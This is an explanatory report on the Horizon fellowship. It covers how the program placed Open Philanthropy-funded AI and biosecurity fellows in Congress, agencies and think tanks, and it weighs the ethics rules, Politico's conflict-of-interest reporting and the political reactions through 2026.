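The House generally bars members from using private money or donated services for official work, but its ethics guidance makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The host office must not give the fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organization, other than through what the fellow learns.

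The Senate relies more on disclosure. Under Senate Rule 41, if someone with outside pay works in an office for more than four weeks, their supervisor must report the source and amount of the pay to the Select Committee on Ethics. The supervisor files a report when the work starts, at the end of each quarter and when the work ends. A fellow who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, which bars staff from using their positions to advance legislation mainly to serve their own financial interests or those of a narrow group they belong to.

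These rules work best when the organization that pays the fellow also has an interest in the legislation. If an oil company paid a fellow, a Senate report would show it, and the House would have good reason to keep that fellow away from energy bills. Horizon, which pays its fellows, is a nonprofit that takes no policy positions and reported no lobbying in 2022. On the Senate form, an office reports the source of the salary, so it can comply by naming Horizon and leaving out its donors. The House rule on benefits to the sponsor is also easy to satisfy if "sponsor" means only Horizon, but would be much harder to satisfy if the term also covered Open Philanthropy, as the ethics experts who spoke to Politico effectively argued it should.

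Both chambers leave daily supervision to the office where a fellow works. Drafting bills is ordinary work for a fellow. Open Philanthropy's call for the 2023 class listed it among the duties of congressional fellows, along with educating members about technology.

### Think tanks

Think tanks mostly set their own rules for hosting fellows, because their staff are not government employees. They can adopt conflict-of-interest policies and disclose who pays their fellows, but the federal rules for agencies and Congress do not require them to. A donor can also fund a think tank both directly and through Horizon. In the year that Good Ventures gave Horizon its launch grant, it gave more to CSET and nearly as much to RAND, and both have hosted Horizon fellows.

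Fellows at think tanks can still influence legislation. Open Philanthropy expected the more experienced ones to brief policymakers and publish reports. A fellow could spend a year at a think tank briefing Senate staff, and no Senate office would have to report who paid the fellow. If the fellow moved to a senator's office for a second year, the supervisor there would have to file the first report as soon as the work began.

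## Politico's 2023 report on AI influence in Congress, and the replies

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* by Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's influence in Washington. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him that the arrangement would push lawmakers to focus on distant, speculative dangers and might help the leading AI companies. Much of the later criticism of Horizon draws on this article.

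### Where the fellows worked

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Todd Young (R-IN) to develop AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), who had just proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop advanced AI. Bordelon also found AI fellows at two congressional committees, and current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. He asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

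| Office | Fellow's field | The office's account |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | AI | Works under senior aides and legislative staff |
| Rounds | AI | No reply |
| Young | Biosecurity | Limited part in AI policy; mostly supports Young's role on a national biotechnology commission |
| Blumenthal | AI; came directly from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI | Works on the committee's priorities under its policy staff |
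| Senate Commerce Committee | AI; later hired full-time | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

Nobody disputed these placements, and Horizon listed many of them on its own website. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two Horizon fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices, in a room with senators and the heads of technology companies. The fellows had access to people writing AI rules.

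Their effect on those rules is much less clear. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to have direct roles in writing AI bills, but he did not identify a bill or clause that any of them wrote. Proof would require drafts, emails or an account from someone in the office. A link to a particular policy is most plausible in Blumenthal's office, where the fellow specialized in AI and the senator had a licensing plan, and least plausible in Young's, where the fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

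### The 2022 selection wording

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. But Bordelon found a Google document from Open Philanthropy, last updated in August 2022, about whom the fellowship would consider. It mentioned people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects. It also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to share any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

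Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" even then. That may be true, but consultants usually know what their client wants, and Open Philanthropy had put what it wanted in writing.

The document is the best evidence that the funder's priorities affected selection, but it dates from just before Horizon became a separate organization, so it is weak evidence about later classes. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it should come before all others, and a program that covers biosecurity would naturally want applicants interested in pandemics. The wording could still have influenced who applied, even if nobody checked applicants' beliefs.

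### Open Philanthropy's other grants in Washington

Horizon was a small part of what Open Philanthropy paid for in Washington. CSET received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023.

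RAND and CSET told Politico that donors do not control their conclusions, and CSET added that some of its researchers emphasize AI's present harms. The Center for a New American Security said only that it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from many sources if the purpose fits its mission.

One RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, did promote a specific policy. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted privacy because the document was unfinished.

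The email is much stronger evidence of an effort to change policy than anything Bordelon reported about the fellows. But Alstott worked for RAND, and Bordelon did not connect any Horizon fellow to the proposal.

### Neglect of present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the predictions of catastrophe "speculative science fiction." He argued that Congress has so little time for technology that it may get only one chance to regulate AI, and that if it addresses the wrong problem, it might not return to the others.

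RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the same criticism to Zwetsloot that November, he said that some people want AI to move faster, others want it to slow down, and those who worry about its risks disagree about which come first. He said Horizon leaves that choice to fellows and their hosts.

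Venkatasubramanian is right that attention in Congress is scarce, and the grants show that his opponents had far more money. There is also some evidence that their arguments worked. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony by Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." But think tank experts gave this testimony in public, and Bordelon named no hearing or bill on present harms that Congress dropped as a result. Civil rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill with Senator Cory Booker in late September 2023.

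Present harms have stayed on the agenda since then. In 2026 Congress was considering the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages, and state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). This counts against the strongest version of the charge, although nobody can know what Congress would have done without Open Philanthropy's money.

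### Licensing and the leading AI companies

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted the government to license companies that work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Both companies had ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, and she worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licensing.

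Levine said the opposite would happen. Rules for the most powerful models would put costs on companies with vast resources, while start-ups and independent researchers would be exempt because their systems are less dangerous.

Both arguments could be right about different companies. A start-up that builds small models would gain if only its largest rivals had to pay for licenses. But one that wanted to overtake OpenAI would eventually have to build a model above the threshold, and would then face the same costs with less money. The outcome would depend on the threshold and the cost of a license, and Congress had not settled either in 2023.

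The two companies also took different sides on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licenses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in June 2023 that he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners." The charge is therefore reasonable as a prediction of what licensing might do, but there was no evidence that fellows promoted licensing to help a company.

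### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He said Horizon's fellows had a conflict of interest by that standard.

The ties Bordelon reported were substantial:

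- Altman led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran.
- Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, the year of its $30 million grant to the company, and stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
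- Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Horizon also had a direct link to OpenAI at first through Toner, who sat on both boards.

Levine answered that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the group, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz said he had invested to promote AI safety and would put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. These replies mostly concern motives, but a conflict of interest exists when someone has a stake in a decision, whatever their reasons for acting, and Moskovitz had a financial stake in Anthropic.

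It is harder to say whether a funder's interest passes to a fellow who works for a senator. The ethics rules generally concern the interests of the fellow and the employer. Stretton wanted the funder's interests considered too, which is a coherent position but stricter than the law. He also overstated the case when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress." Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker with ties to two AI companies, and no AI company paid Horizon's fellows.

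Some fellows came directly from AI companies. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle that former employees do not necessarily support those companies, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. He also told Politico that Horizon doesn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. The Senate offices that answered said that senators set policy and senior staff supervise the fellows. These statements come from interested parties, but Bordelon reported no instruction from Horizon or a donor that would contradict them.

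### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using a nominally separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

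Skaggs had good reason to ask for fuller disclosure. Levine and Zwetsloot would not give current figures for Open Philanthropy's funding, and a Senate office could report a fellow's salary without naming Horizon's donors. But the evidence does not show that anyone created Horizon to hide Open Philanthropy's role. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship under its own name, and Horizon published the names and backgrounds of fellows. A separate nonprofit also had an ordinary purpose, which was to hire staff and raise money from other donors.

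### Reactions and Bordelon's later articles

Four days after Politico's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence." This claim went further than Bordelon's evidence, some of which came from Horizon's website. For scale, Lazzaro also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

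In Semafor, Matsakis described several new AI policy groups in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism. She thought lawmakers would need to hear from people outside that circle. Not all the money came from Open Philanthropy. One founder was funding his group himself, and another group had anonymous donors from technology and finance.

Effective altruists disagreed about the article online. Some thought Bordelon held critics of the movement to a lower standard than its defenders, and objected that he let Venkatasubramanian ask what the basis for fears about AI was without mentioning how much the movement had written about it. Others thought the conflict-of-interest charge was fair. One commenter accepted the charge but guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other attempts by companies and foundations to influence Congress.

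In December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AAAS had placed six new AI fellows in Congress. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the program's money. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the AAAS fellows. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where they worked.

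Stretton called this arrangement a conflict of interest too. It was a clearer case than Horizon's because companies that Congress might regulate were paying directly. Horizon refuses company money for itself, but it gave AAAS $150,000 for this program. Zwetsloot described the money as "leftover general funds" for an urgent need.

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, raised the separate problem that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up expertise of its own. Zwetsloot had made much the same point.

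Later that month, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that more than half a dozen skeptical AI and biosecurity researchers believed staffers funded by Open Philanthropy were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. The article added critics but little new evidence about fellows' work. Bordelon's December article gave clear evidence that RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had helped write policy. It reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI.

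By February 2024, two nonprofits that warned of extinction, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, were lobbying openly, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Any control Open Philanthropy's network had over Washington in 2023 was short-lived, as IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were soon lobbying on the other side. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, told Politico in 2024 that he would need to know the specific threat before he legislated.

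### Republican criticism and Senator Cruz's investigation

The first critics mostly feared that Horizon's funder would shield AI companies from regulation. Conservatives used the same facts to argue that the funder wanted too much regulation. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, retold Bordelon's article as a story about a "left-wing" billionaire's network.

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation and asked four agencies to list staff who worked on AI under outside arrangements such as IPA assignments (*Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). His letter to the Commerce Department cited Bordelon's October 2023 article for the concern that fellows were serving their funders (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz pointed out that agencies do not have to report IPA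 assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, which is a real gap in oversight. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside," although one of his main examples was Moskovitz, an individual donor.

In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in Biden's order. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, named Horizon and said that Matheny sat on its board. It wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz's committee had hosted a Horizon fellow and later hired that person full-time.

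In November 2025, the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give US customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon's profiles describe two other fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department.

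Many effective altruists support controls on chip sales to China, so these fellows did work on a policy that people close to the funder favor. But many national security hawks support the controls too, and a Republican senator would not need a fellow's prompting to do so. Some fellows have also published essays disputing predictions of an AI apocalypse and opposing heavy regulation.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had used an IPA assignment to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan, who came through Georgetown rather than Horizon, helped design limits on chip exports to China and said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often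 support people who already agree with them, a caution that also applies to Horizon's fellows.

### Licensing and the Anthropic stake by 2026

The Blumenthal and Hawley licensing plan did not become law. The Great American AI Act, Congress's proposal for governing the most advanced models, was still a draft in June 2026. It came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

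The idea of government approval returned in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering an order that would require testing and approval before companies released new models, according to Encode, an AI policy group. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the process to the approval of "an FDA drug." Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) pointed out that Trump's advisers had previously attacked licensing as a burden.

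Trump then backed off that order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying him not to sign it. At least one very rich AI company saw more to lose than to gain from federal approval. This doesn't refute Raji, whose concern was OpenAI and Anthropic, but it makes it harder to claim that large companies in general want licensing.

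Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit in 2025. The Washington Examiner says he did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The move is consistent with his 2023 promise and largely answers the charge that he could profit personally from AI rules. But the nonprofit still has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, because a higher share price would give it more money to donate.

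Other ties have become closer. Anthropic had hired Karnofsky by February 2025. Coefficient Giving is a favorite of Anthropic executives and was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If those executives donate their wealth through Coefficient Giving, Horizon's original funder, it could come to depend partly on money from an AI company's staff.

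### The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism

In November 2025 Sacks, still at the White House, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz and other effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He had also accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

A 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put spending by a donor network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's account of that report deceptive. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare, so a total like this is little evidence about AI policy funding unless it is broken down by cause.

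In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. By September, officials were attacking the wider effective altruism movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric."

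The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organizations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies. Neither that headline nor the officials' quoted remarks mention Horizon. Two months earlier, Horizon had been recruiting fellows to work on AI security in the same administration.
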